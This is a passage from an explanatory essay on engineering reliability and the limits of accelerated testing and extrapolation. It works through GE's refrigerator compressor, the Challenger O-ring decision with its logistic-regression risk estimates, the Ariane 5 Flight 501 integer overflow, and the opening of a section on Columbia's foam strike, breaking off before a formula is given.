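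AT&T's experience with a new lead-acid battery supports his caution. Meeker reports that an accelerated test of the 1972 design predicted a life of 70 years. With an acceleration factor of 10, engineers would have needed a seven-year test to cover that period. AT&T installed hundreds of thousands of the batteries during the 1970s. Problems began in 1978, and the company had to replace a large proportion of them.

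GE's rotary compressors already worked in air conditioners, but that experience was weak evidence about the refrigerator compressor. A home air conditioner typically stands idle for much of the year, while a refrigerator runs in every season. GE had also changed the metal of a key part for the refrigerator.

### Finding weak points and predicting life

Engineers use the term "accelerated test" for two procedures with different purposes. After a test to find weak points, such as the highly accelerated life testing described earlier, they look for the cause of each failure, decide whether the same failure could occur in ordinary use, and change the design if it could. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* mentions one wrong decision that led to a costly effort to remove a failure that would never have happened in service. The results of these tests are a poor basis for predicting how long the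 product will last, because the stresses are so severe and the engineers keep changing the design.

In a test to predict life, engineers usually know beforehand which failure mode they are studying and how stress affects it. They choose several levels of stress and record when units fail at each. In one such test, of an electronic device meant to operate at 10 °C, the results were:

| Temperature | Units tested | Units failed |
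|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 30 | 0 |
| 40 °C | 100 | 10 |
| 60 °C | 20 | 9 |
| 80 °C | 15 | 14 |

The analysts used the failures at the three higher temperatures to estimate how heat shortened the device's life, then extended that relation down to 10 °C. The 30 units at 10 °C could not have provided the estimate on their own, because none of them failed.

A test without failures therefore reveals no weak points to correct and doesn't show how life depends on stress. According to *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing*, some people nevertheless claim to have demonstrated a product's reliability after testing a handful of units at a single high stress with few or no failures. That claim depends on an assumed relation between stress and failure, which the test has not measured. GE's year without failures didn't establish that relation either.

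Accelerated testing can work well for compressors when engineers know which failures to reproduce. In *Reliability design and case study of a refrigerator compressor*, Woo, Pecht and O'Neal studied a later model with a newly designed crankshaft. In the laboratory, the compressors locked up and their crankshafts wore, much as in units that had failed in the field. The team used the tests to identify which crankshaft features mattered, including the position of the holes and a groove. But the team could compare its results with failed units from customers, which GE did not have before it began selling its compressor.

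### What could have helped GE

The simplest precaution would have been to continue the test after sales began. If GE had started running compressors non-stop a year before the first sale, the test units would have logged about 21,900 hours by eighteen months after that sale, compared with about 6,000 for the earliest customers' units. The test units would probably have failed first if running time caused the failures, but a longer run of the same test might still have missed failures caused by something about kitchens.

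GE could also have measured wear instead of waiting for compressors to stop. In the test described above, none of the light-emitting diodes had failed outright. The engineers recorded how each one dimmed, defined failure as a fall to 60% of its original brightness, and estimated when it would reach that point. GE's engineers could have opened a few working compressors at intervals and measured the part made from the cheaper metal. Steady wear would have been a sign of trouble, although they would still have needed to know how much wear the part could withstand.

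A failure mode and effects analysis might have led the team to examine that part before the test began. The row for it would have listed a required life of perhaps 15 years and a new metal with no record of use in refrigerators. The team could not have given a well-founded occurrence rating, but the row would have shown why a year without failures was not enough.

Finally, GE could have increased production more slowly. If it had made only 100,000 compressors before the earliest had spent two years in kitchens, replacing them at $450 each would have cost about $45 million. The delay would also have cost GE money, because it was already losing sales and its old compressor was less efficient.

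## Challenger: a launch colder than any before it

The space shuttle Challenger launched on 28 January 1986 in colder weather than any shuttle before it. Unlike GE's engineers, who saw no failures before they sold their compressor, NASA's engineers had seen plenty of damage to the booster rockets' seals on earlier flights. During Challenger's launch, hot gas leaked through a joint in the right-hand booster, and the resulting flame reached the shuttle's fuel tank. The vehicle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident traced the leak to the rubber seals in that joint.

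### How the joint sealed

Each of the shuttle's two boosters consisted of four steel cases filled with solid fuel. Workers stacked the cases at the launch site, forming three "field joints" in each booster, six in all. At each joint, the rim of the upper case slotted into a groove in the lower one. Two rubber O-rings, each about 7 mm thick, ran around the joint one behind the other to close the gap between the metal parts, and putty shielded them from the burning fuel. Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, designed the joint so that the pressure at ignition would push the first ring into the gap and seal it, with the second ring as a backup.

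Thiokol expected the pressure to close the gap. In 1977, its engineers tested the strength of a steel case by filling it with water at one and a half times the normal operating pressure. The steel held, but the gap at the first ring opened by as much as 1.3 mm. Engineers called this movement joint rotation, and because of it, a ring had to seal almost at once, before the gap grew too wide. The Commission calculated that in the joint that failed on Challenger, the gap widened by up to 0.7 mm at the first ring and 0.4 mm at the second within 0.6 seconds of ignition.

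A ring that has been compressed for weeks must spring back to follow the moving metal, and cold rubber springs back slowly. A ring at 75 °F (24 °C) recovered its shape five times as readily as one at 30 °F (−1 °C). Thiokol had measured the effect in early 1985 by squeezing rings between metal plates and then pulling the plates apart at roughly the speed at which the joint opens. According to the Presidential Commission, a ring at 100 °F (38 °C) stayed in contact with the metal. At 75 °F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 °F (10 °C) it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

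Shuttles had nevertheless flown safely at 75 °F, because the seal relied mainly on gas pressure to push the ring into place. Cold interferes with that too, because a tightly squeezed ring fills its groove, and if it is too stiff to spring back, the gas can't get behind it.

### The evidence on 27 January

The shuttle had flown 24 times. One pair of boosters had sunk at sea, so engineers could inspect the rings from 23 flights, with joint temperatures from 53 to 81 °F (12 to 27 °C). The forecast for the launch was 31 °F (−1 °C), 22 Fahrenheit degrees below the lowest of those temperatures.

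Seven of the 23 flights had come back with heat damage in the field joints. In most cases hot gas had eroded a ring, and in some it had blown past the ring and left soot behind. Sorted by temperature, the flights were:

| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with field joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63 °F | 4 | 4 |
| 66 to 70 °F | 10 | 2 |
| 72 to 81 °F | 9 | 1 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been

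7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20 = 0.004

or about one in 250. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, since the choice of the coldest four comes from looking at the results first.

The leak check was a rival explanation for the damage. Before each launch, technicians checked the seals by pumping air between the two rings. From early 1984 they used a pressure of 200 pounds per square inch on the field joints, up from 50 on the early flights. The higher pressure could blow holes in the putty that later let jets of hot gas reach the first ring. All four of the coldest flights had gone through the 200-pound check, but so had 11 warmer flights, and only two of those had field joint damage. The leak check may have contributed, but it doesn't explain why the damage was concentrated in the cold flights.

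Some evidence pointed the other way. Thiokol had fired test motors on the ground with joints at 40, 45 and 49 °F, and their O-rings showed no damage. But workers had assembled those motors horizontally, and the Commission lists no leak check pressure for them, so their putty may have had fewer holes. Even the coldest firing was nine degrees warmer than the forecast.

### The teleconference

On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a teleconference with NASA managers at Kennedy Space Center and Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, argued against launching. He later told the Presidential Commission that his main evidence was the January 1985 flight at 53 °F, after which he had found jet-black grease between the rings of two joints. When someone asked him to quantify his concern,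 he said he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that gas had also passed a ring on a flight at 75 °F, and Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had left much more soot. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended not launching with the rings below 53 °F.

Bruce Hoadley, a statistician who later worked on the National Research Council's audit, reports that data on the flights with damaged field joints played an important role in the discussion. The Presidential Commission afterwards printed two plots of these data. The first shows only the flights with damage, which are scattered between 53 and 75 °F, so temperature appears to matter little. The second adds the 16 flights without damage, all at 66 °F or warmer. Without those 16 flights, readers can't compare how often damage occurred at different temperatures.

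George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project there, did not accept the reasoning. Thiokol's staff left the call for half an hour to confer privately. Their managers considered tests in which rings with cuts 3.2 mm deep had still sealed. Those tests measured how much rubber a ring could lose, but Boisjoly was worried that a cold ring would move too late. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then approved the launch.

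Lund testified that in earlier reviews Thiokol always had to show that the boosters were ready to fly. That night he and his colleagues tried instead to prove that the motor would fail, and could not. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that such a proof was impossible. Five of Challenger's six field joints did not fail, so a proof that cold joints always leak would have been wrong. The engineers could only have argued that the risk was too high, and they had no estimate of it. The officials who gave final approval for the launch never heard about Thiokol's first recommendation.

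### Erosion and catastrophic failure

The National Research Council's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, an appendix to its 1988 audit, shows how an estimate could have been made from the earlier flights. The Council presented it only as an illustration. It used logistic regression, a standard method for relating the probability of an event to a measured quantity. For joints that had gone through the 200-pound leak check, the result was

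logit(p) = 8.3 − 0.17t

where p is the probability that the first ring in a field joint erodes, t is the joint temperature in °F, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). At 31 °F the right-hand side is 3.03. The odds are therefore e^3.03, or about 21 to 1, and p is 0.95. At 53 °F, the same formula gives 0.33. The 90% confidence interval at 31 °F ran from 0.5 to 1.0, and the Council remarked that the extrapolation had introduced considerable uncertainty.

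That 0.95 is the probability of erosion in one joint, which is far from the probability of losing the shuttle. First rings in seven field joints had eroded on earlier flights and every crew had come home. For an accident to follow, gas also had to blow past the first ring and defeat the second. The Council estimated each step separately:

| Step | Probability at 31 °F | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First ring erodes | 0.95 | Logistic regression |
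| Gas blows past the eroded ring | 0.292 | 7 of 24 eroded rings |
| Second ring erodes too | 0.286 | 2 of 7 such cases |
| Second ring then fails | Unknown | No failure before Challenger |
| Shuttle is lost | About 1 | Judgement |

The known figures multiply to about 0.079 per joint. If the unknown probability is 0.25, each joint has a 2% chance of failing catastrophically, and the chance that at least one of the six fails this way is about 11%. Under the same assumption, the Council's 90% interval for the whole mission was 1% to 12%.

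Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Hoadley published a fuller analysis in 1989. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field joint failure was at least 13% at 31 °F and about 2% at 60 °F (16 °C). By those estimates, waiting for a 60 °F day would have removed most of the risk of such a failure.

The second and third probabilities in the table come from flights at 53 °F and above. The Council found no statistically significant effect of temperature on either, but with 24 rings and seven cases it could have detected only a very large one. A cold ring seals late, so gas should blow past it more often, and the Council's figures for these steps may be too low for 31 °F.

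### Other curves through the same flights

In *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated with Space Shuttle O-Ring Data* (1991), the statistician Michael Lavine objected that other curves also fit the flight data but give very different results at 31 °F. The data can't determine which curve is right at that temperature. For example, a curve could match the Council's down to 53 °F and then level off, keeping the probability of erosion at 0.33 for any colder joint. It would fit all 23 flights exactly as well as the Council's curve, because no flight had a joint colder than 53 °F.

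The choice of curve changes the estimated risk to the shuttle, and so does the unknown probability that the second ring fails once it has eroded:

| Chance that an eroded second ring fails | Risk of losing the shuttle, Council's curve | Risk of losing the shuttle, levelled curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 11% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 8% |
| 1 | 39% | 15% |

The flights before Challenger are consistent with every figure in this table. But erosion in at least one of the six joints was very likely on both curves, with a probability of 91% on the levelled curve and almost 100% on the Council's.

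Knowledge of the mechanism can narrow the choice of curve. A third curve that rises as the temperature falls to 53 °F and then drops back towards zero would also fit the flights, but nobody has a reason to think that rubber seals faster at 31 °F than at 53 °F. The bench tests make the levelled curve doubtful too, since the rings performed much worse at 50 °F than at 75 °F, but these tests don't give the height of the curve at 31 °F.

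Later statisticians have tried to address the problem with better models. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, called the step to 31 °F an "enormous extrapolation" and proposed a model whose structure, they argued, remains correct at any temperature. A correct structure removes one source of error, but the model's estimates for 31 °F must still rest on data from warmer flights or on other evidence about cold joints.

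### Prediction or refusal

Thiokol's first recommendation did not depend on any of these curves. The engineers said they had no experience below 53 °F, the worst soot had come from the coldest flight, and cold rubber responds more slowly. These are good reasons not to launch, even though they don't yield a probability. The flight data alone could not support a precise prediction of either success or disaster at 31 °F.

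A rule against going beyond experience forbids every first attempt. A year earlier, it would have stopped the January 1985 flight, because the coldest previous flight had been at 57 °F. Mulloy complained during the teleconference that Thiokol's recommendation might keep the shuttle from launching until April. NASA needed to extend the envelope without risking a crew, which meant testing the joint in the cold.

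The Presidential Commission describes such tests, which investigators ran after the accident in a small fixture that reproduced the opening of the gap and the rise in pressure. When the gap started at 0.1 mm, as it probably had in the joint that failed, the rings did not seal at 25 °F (−4 °C) and sealed only marginally at 40 to 50 °F. They had to be at least 55 °F (13 °C) to seal consistently without letting some gas past. When the gap started at 0.5 mm, most sealed even at 25 °F, because a less tightly squeezed ring leaves room for the gas to get behind it.

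An engineer who had tested only the wider gap could have used the results to justify the launch. Engineers had to vary temperature and gap size together, as with heat and moisture in the layered device described earlier. The fixture also kept the gap uniform all the way around, unlike a full-size joint, so even these results required some extrapolation. They would still have given the managers much better evidence than a curve fitted to warmer flights.

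### A backup that might not work

NASA's failure mode and effects analysis had identified the danger years before. In November 1980, analysts rated the field joint Criticality 1R, which counted the second ring as a backup. But they noted that joint rotation loosened the second ring once the motor reached about 40% of its maximum pressure, and that nobody knew whether the ring would seal after that. According to the Presidential Commission, further tests led managers at Marshall to change the rating to Criticality 1 in December 1982. The revised entry treated a leak past the first ring as a single failure that could cause the "loss of mission, vehicle and crew".

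In March 1983, a week before the next launch, Michael Weeks, a senior official at NASA headquarters, approved the waiver that allowed the shuttle to keep flying with the booster joint. He later recalled that people in the programme had thought of the boosters as "one of the least worrisome things we had".

The new rating had little effect on how people thought about the joint. Howard McIntosh, the Thiokol engineer who had written the case for flying with a single working seal, told investigators, "I thought it was already 1R." Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, believed the second ring would work unless the parts fit together unusually badly, and that even then it would work for the first 170 milliseconds. Documents tracking the erosion still gave the old rating. In February 1985, a month after the flight at 53 °F, NASA's top-level review accepted the damage partly because of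 "redundancy".

Lovingood's view might have been reasonable if poor fit had been the only danger. When engineers assessed the backup in 1982 and 1983, they considered the dimensions of the metal parts but not the effect of temperature on the rubber. Cold slows both rings in every joint at the same time, so the second ring was least dependable in the conditions most likely to make the first one fail.

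The written case for keeping the joint also relied on an older rocket, the Titan III, whose joints had a single O-ring and an excellent record. But the insulation of neighbouring Titan cases fitted tightly together, and the designers did not intend the O-ring to bear the main pressure. Thiokol's O-rings had only putty in front of them, so the Titan's record came from seals used in less demanding conditions.

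The analysis identified the right failure mode and effect, but it did not assess cold launches separately or present the bench results at 50 °F with such an assessment. No one from NASA's safety staff was at the 27 January teleconference to bring up the rating. The Presidential Commission found that nobody had thought to invite them.

### How damage came to be accepted

Thiokol and NASA had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings at all. When it did, they worked out how much damage a ring could take and went on flying. The main steps were:

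| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | First ring in a field joint eroded by 1.3 mm | Not reported to the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | First rings eroded in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Accepted: calculated maximum of 2.3 mm, and a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 2.4 mm missing |
| January 1985 | Gas passed first rings and heated a second ring | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
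| April 1985 | First ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 4.3 mm; second ring eroded by 0.8 mm | Formal launch constraint, which Mulloy waived for every later flight |

The damage in April 1985 was almost twice the calculated maximum. Mulloy explained to the Commission that the calculation had assumed the first ring sealed, and this one had not. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that this should have cast doubt on the similar calculation for the field joints. Mulloy replied that his team had blamed a leak check too weak to reveal a bad ring, and that the field joints were already getting the stronger check.

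The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, engineers first saw the damage as a departure from the design. They studied it, explained it, found a safety margin, and recommended flying. When the shuttle returned safely, they came to expect that amount of damage and judged the next problem against it. Vaughan argued that people had mostly followed NASA's procedures. The Commission put more blame on managers, saying they had played down the problem in briefings.

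The testimony gives some support to both. Managers did overrule the engineers the night before the launch. But Boisjoly said he had been comfortable flying under normal circumstances, "normal being within the data base we had", so the engineers had come to accept some damage too. Vaughan's account helps explain why Boisjoly's warning had so little effect: everyone had learned from the reviews to expect numbers, and he had none for 31 °F.

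In a personal appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The designers had not intended the rings to erode, so erosion was a sign that they did not understand the joint. Officials had claimed a safety factor of three because a ring had eroded only a third of the way to failure. Feynman replied that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under its intended load, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it is still standing.

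He also found that people at NASA disagreed widely about the risk. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) recounts that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100, and managers at one in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically once in every 34 to 59 launches.

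The earlier launches were only weak evidence of safety. By the zero-failure formula, 24 launches without a loss rule out only loss rates above about 12% at 95% confidence. Supporting the managers' figure would have taken about 300,000 launches without a loss. The four flights with joints at 63 °F or below rule out only loss rates above about 53% in that range, and no flight had launched at 31 °F.

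## Ariane 5 Flight 501: software reused on a different flight path

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its main engine received the command to ignite. Its guidance units were almost the same as those of its predecessor, Ariane 4. Tim Furniss reported in Flight International that they had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches. A single ground test before the flight would have shown what the guidance software would do on Ariane 5's flight path, whereas nobody before Challenger could calculate exactly how a cold seal would behave.

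Nobody was on board, but *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) put the loss at about 1.9 billion French francs, or $370 million. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency CNES appointed an independent Inquiry Board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. The rest of this section relies mainly on the board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), presented six weeks after the launch.

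### From an oversized number to the break-up

A rocket's inertial reference unit contains gyroscopes, accelerometers, and a computer that uses their measurements to calculate which way the rocket is pointing and how fast it is moving. On Ariane 5, the unit sent these results to the main on-board computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two units with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running alongside it as a backup.

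Each unit also had an alignment function, which prepared its sensors before launch. To check precision, the function calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depended on the horizontal velocity that the sensors measured. The software first stored this number in a 64-bit floating-point format and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which has a much smaller range, from −32,768 to 32,767.

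Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the horizontal bias grew too large for the 16-bit format. The conversion failed and raised an exception, a signal that a program can't carry out an instruction. The programmers had not protected this particular conversion, so the unit followed its general rule for exceptions, which was to signal a failure, save the details in memory and shut down the processor.

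The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit about a twentieth of a second later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data about its failure, which the on-board computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore the boosters from the main stage. This separation triggered the self-destruct system.

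| Time from ignition command | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 seconds | Inertial units enter flight mode, with the alignment function set to run for 50 more seconds |
| About 7 seconds | Lift-off |
| 36.7 seconds | Backup unit shuts down |
| About 36.75 seconds | Active unit shuts down |
| 39 seconds | Rocket breaks up |
| 47 seconds | Alignment function would have stopped |

The evidence for this sequence is unusually strong. Searchers recovered both units from the swamp and savanna near the launch pad, and investigators read the details of the failure from the units' memory. Simulations using the unit's software and the actual flight path reproduced the failure.

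### Why the alignment function was still running

The alignment function served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. Its calculations were valid only while the rocket stood still at a known position. In flight, it processed the rocket's real movement as sensor error, so its results were meaningless.

The reason for running the alignment function dated back more than ten years, to earlier Ariane rockets. On Ariane 4, the inertial units entered flight mode nine seconds before ignition. If controllers halted the countdown in the next few seconds, they would normally have had to align the units again, which took 45 minutes or more and could make them miss a short launch window. The designers therefore kept the function running for 50 seconds after the start of flight mode, long enough for the ground equipment to take back control. Launch teams used this feature once, in 1989.

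Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature. The project kept it for what the Board called "commonality reasons", presumably because engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked well. That caution is often sensible, since any change can introduce errors, but here the unchanged code behaved differently because its inputs had changed. The overflow would not have happened if the function had stopped at lift-off, or if the bias had stayed within range for another ten seconds.

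### The analysis that nearly caught it

The software's designers had recognized that a conversion could overflow. They examined every operation that might raise an exception and found seven variables at risk. Each protection used some of the unit's processing capacity, and the project had set a target of using no more than 80% of it, so the designers protected only four variables. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they believed that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

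Nuseibeh (1997), in *Ariane 5*, argues that this decision was correct at the time and became wrong when the requirements changed. The Board was more critical. It found that Ariane 4's flight path did keep the bias within the limit, with an adequate margin, but that the designers had not fully analysed what values it could take after lift-off. They had therefore not established how far their conclusion depended on the rocket being Ariane 4.

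The Board did not publish values of the bias, but an invented example shows how a large margin could disappear. If the bias grew in proportion to horizontal velocity and peaked at 8,000 on Ariane 4, it would reach only about a quarter of the 32,767 limit, and an engineer could reasonably call the margin ample. On a rocket that gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, it would reach 40,000 and overflow. Under the same assumptions, any Ariane 4 peak above 6,553 would overflow on Ariane 5.

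Someone could have made this comparison with the real figures, but the Board found no evidence that anyone had used flight path data to analyse the unprotected variables. The project's partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the inertial unit's specification. Later reviewers had little chance of noticing the problem, because the source code did not include the reason for leaving the three variables unprotected, and the reasoning was hard to find in a large body of documents.

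The 57 successful launches could not make up for the missing comparison. By the zero-failure formula, they rule out only failure rates above about 5% at 95% confidence, and only for flights like Ariane 4's. More Ariane 4 launches would have lowered that limit, but none would have produced a bias too large for the format. The conversion would fail every time the number was too large, unlike a bearing, which may survive one overload and fail at the next.

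### Why the backup failed too

Duplicate units are a good defence against random hardware faults, such as a cracked solder joint, because independent faults will seldom disable both units on the same flight. A second unit adds almost no protection against a design error, because identical programs that receive nearly identical measurements will make the same mistake at nearly the same time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

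According to the Lions Board, the rule for exceptions came from the Ariane programme's habit of addressing only random hardware failures. Shutting down a unit with a hardware fault and switching to a healthy backup is sensible. The assumption that failures are random hardware faults also underlies any failure mode and effects analysis that considers one broken component at a time. On Flight 501, the rule shut down both units although neither had a hardware fault.

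Adding more copies would not have helped. Le Lann points out that many systems rely on identical copies even though nobody has proved their design correct, and that a design fault then disables every copy. With three units, the on-board computer could have outvoted one that was sending bad data, but this fault would have shut down all three. He says designers can either prove that the design is free of such faults or build the backup differently.

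A backup with different software might have saved the rocket if, for example, it had stored the bias in a larger format. But separate teams can make the same mistake, especially if they work from the same specification. In this case, the specification did not include Ariane 5's flight path.

The Board also suggested letting the units continue to send their best estimates after an error. This would have worked on Flight 501, because the error arose in a function that the rocket no longer needed. Ken Garlington, a Lockheed Martin engineer who worked on flight control software for military aircraft, warned that it could hide the random faults that the shutdown rule was meant to catch. A unit with a broken gyroscope might keep sending plausible but wrong data when the backup should have taken over. The Board's recommendation to confine exceptions to individual tasks, where feasible, partly avoids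 this problem. The unit could then have stopped the alignment function and continued to calculate the rocket's position and direction.

### Tests that left out the flight path

Engineers tested each piece of Ariane 5's equipment, then the assembled stages, and finally the whole flight control system. Each level of testing was supposed to cover what the previous one could not. The inertial unit went through every level, but no one ran its software on the flight path it was going to follow.

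The equipment-level environmental tests were rigorous and went beyond the conditions engineers expected on Ariane 5. They did not include the rocket's countdown, flight sequence or flight path, mainly because the specification left out the flight path. The supplier could therefore meet every written requirement without testing for it.

No laboratory can reproduce a launch's acceleration on a complete inertial reference unit, but engineers could have mounted one on a turntable to reproduce the rocket's rotation and fed it artificial accelerometer signals calculated from the planned flight. The Board concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault. Simulating the planned flight would have been enough, because the failure occurred on a normal flight with nothing else wrong.

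The other opportunity came at the system level, where engineers ran many simulations of complete flights. In these closed-loop tests, the on-board computer steered a simulated rocket and received the resulting measurements. The tests used the correct flight path and much of the real equipment, but software models replaced the two inertial units. According to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the simulations did not take the alignment function into account. Without that function, which caused the real unit to fail, the models could not reproduce the failure.

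The project had originally planned to include the real units, using artificial signals for both the gyroscopes and the accelerometers. It dropped the plan in 1992 for four reasons:

- The equipment tests should already have qualified the units fully.
- The artificial signals were not precise enough to test the accuracy of navigation.
- Engineers could simulate a unit's failures with a model but not with real equipment.
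- The unit worked in steps of one millisecond and the simulator in steps of six, which complicated the connection and could reduce precision further.

The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but disagreed with the decision. Checking navigation accuracy required a precise signal, but engineers could have done that separately by analysis and computer simulation. A rough signal would have been enough to show whether the units kept working. A few tests did connect a real unit to the on-board computer, but the Board understood that these tests checked only electrical connections and basic communication.

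The first of the four reasons was the most damaging. The equipment tests left out the flight path, and the system tests left out the real unit on the assumption that the equipment tests had covered it. An engineer looking at either set of results could have believed that the other set covered what was missing. The Board's rule is to replace equipment with a simulator only after checking carefully that earlier tests have covered everything the simulator leaves out.

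ESA promised to follow all the Board's recommendations. It would switch off the alignment function after lift-off, stop the processors from shutting down when they detected a fault, and run real flight paths on the unit's electronics. Furniss reported that the new measures could cost up to $320 million.

### Declaring a unit's operating limits

The Board also wanted suppliers to state what their equipment could not do. A specification normally lists what a device must do, but engineers' design choices create further limits that nobody asked for. For example, the inertial unit stopped working above a certain horizontal velocity because of the choice of a 16-bit format, the missing protection and the shutdown rule. The unit's specification didn't mention this limit.

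The Board said that such a declaration should be mandatory for every mission-critical device and would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's flight path. For this unit, the supplier might have written that the alignment function would shut down the processor if horizontal velocity exceeded a stated figure within 50 seconds of the start of flight mode. A flight engineer who knew nothing about the software could have compared that figure with the planned path.

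A declared limit is more useful for this purpose than a record of successful flights, because it would have given the point at which this unit was certain to fail. A reader can learn part of the tested envelope from the flight record, but not how far beyond it, if at all, the unit would work.

Engineers can declare only the limits they know about. Wes Groleau, a software engineer at Hughes Defense Communications, thought lists of such limits were almost certain to be incomplete. The horizontal bias limit was easier to declare than most, because the designers had already identified the variable as one of seven that were risky. They could have published their reasoning as a stated restriction with little extra work. The Board's other recommendations address limits that are harder to see. It asked reviewers to search the flight software for unstated assumptions about the values it would receive,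 and to check the range of every internal variable. It also wanted specifications and tests to include flight path data, because engineers can't apply a declared velocity limit without knowing how fast the rocket will go.

### Would a software contract have prevented the loss?

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, proposed writing such limits into the program. Each piece of software has a contract with a precondition, which states what must be true before another part of the program uses it, and a postcondition, which states what it will then deliver. For the conversion that failed, they suggested a precondition that the horizontal bias not exceed a stated maximum. Meyer had designed Eiffel, a programming language that supports contracts directly, and his company sold it.

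Jézéquel and Meyer called the loss a "reuse specification error" because engineers had reused a module without a precise statement of the conditions it needed. They thought that contracts, which state such conditions in the code, would probably have prevented the crash. A program can check its preconditions automatically during tests, which might have caught the error. It can also check them in flight, though Jézéquel and Meyer doubted that Ariane's processors could spare the time. Their main argument was that quality reviewers would have seen the precondition and checked whether Ariane 5 satisfied it.

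Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, replied that this was far from certain. His first draft (1997) listed five things that would all have had to happen. The programmers would have had to write the right precondition. The reviewers would have needed enough expertise, and they would have had to read the code rather than other documents and pick out this precondition from all the others. Finally, they would have needed Ariane 5's flight path, which the partners had left out of the specification.

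He showed that the first step was not easy by pointing out two mistakes in the proposed precondition. It checked a bias that was already an integer, but the failure happened before that check could take place, while the software was converting a floating-point number to an integer. It also set only an upper limit, so a value of −40,000 would have satisfied it despite being too large in magnitude for the 16-bit format. The mistakes are simple to correct and appeared in a short magazine example, but two experts wrote that example after the accident, when they knew what had gone wrong.

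Automatic checks would have added little. Tests with Ariane 4's flight path would not have violated the precondition, and tests with Ariane 5's would have shut down the unit, which engineers would have noticed without any contract. Checks left on during the flight would have raised an exception, and the unit was designed to shut down when that happened. To save the rocket, the designers would also have needed a better response to the exception.

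The case for contracts therefore rests on documentation. Robert Dewar, a prominent supporter of Ada, the rival language the unit's software was written in, agreed that the accident was a good example of why interfaces need complete requirements. But he found the argument that Eiffel would have prevented it "entirely unconvincing", since almost any extra care at this point would have prevented it. On the web page that carries Dewar's comments, Jézéquel replied that contracts were neither sufficient nor necessary, but that it was necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context. This claim is much weaker than "probably yes" and better supported.

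Peter Ladkin (1998), a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, judged Garlington's criticism broadly correct and classified the accident as a requirements error. He still agreed with Jézéquel and Meyer that programmers should have to document their assumptions about the range of data. Documentation would give safety reviewers a chance to notice such an assumption, though they could still overlook it.

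The contract also had to be where the engineers choosing the inertial unit for Ariane 5 would see it. In a newsgroup exchange between Meyer and Gillon (2000), David Gillon pointed out that the Ariane engineers had reused a whole inertial unit rather than a piece of software. Jézéquel and Meyer had described Ariane 5 software calling an Ariane 4 routine, but the routine and the code that called it were both inside the reused unit. A precondition on the conversion would have been hidden there too. The unit's own specification had to give the limit as a horizontal velocity, so that the engineers choosing the unit could compare it with the flight path.

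## Columbia: a damage model used on debris hundreds of times larger than its test data

During the space shuttle Columbia's last flight, engineers compared the debris strike they had to assess with their damage formula's test data. They noted that the strike was far outside the data, but still relied on the formula's record in tests with small debris. Before Ariane 5 flew, by contrast, nobody compared the guidance unit's limit with the planned flight path.

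Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), foam had broken off the same part of the tank on at least six earlier flights, and NASA had come to accept this, much as it had accepted the O-ring damage before Challenger. On 1 February, as Columbia returned to Earth, hot gas entered the wing through a hole in its leading edge. The shuttle broke up, killing all seven people on board.

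Cameras had recorded the foam hitting the wing, but the film did not show the damage. Over the first weekend of the flight, analysts at Boeing, a NASA contractor, used the film to estimate the foam's size and speed. Their largest size estimate was 20 by 16 by 6 inches, or 1,920 cubic inches (about 31 litres). They used a formula called Crater to predict the damage to the wing.

### How Crater works

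Insulating tiles protected the shuttle's aluminium underside from the heat of re-entry. Crater estimates how deep a piece of debris will penetrate a tile. Engineers developed the original equation in 1966 to study micrometeoroid damage during the Apollo programme, and adapted it for shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985. NASA mostly used it on launch days, to assess ice falling off the tank. The equation is

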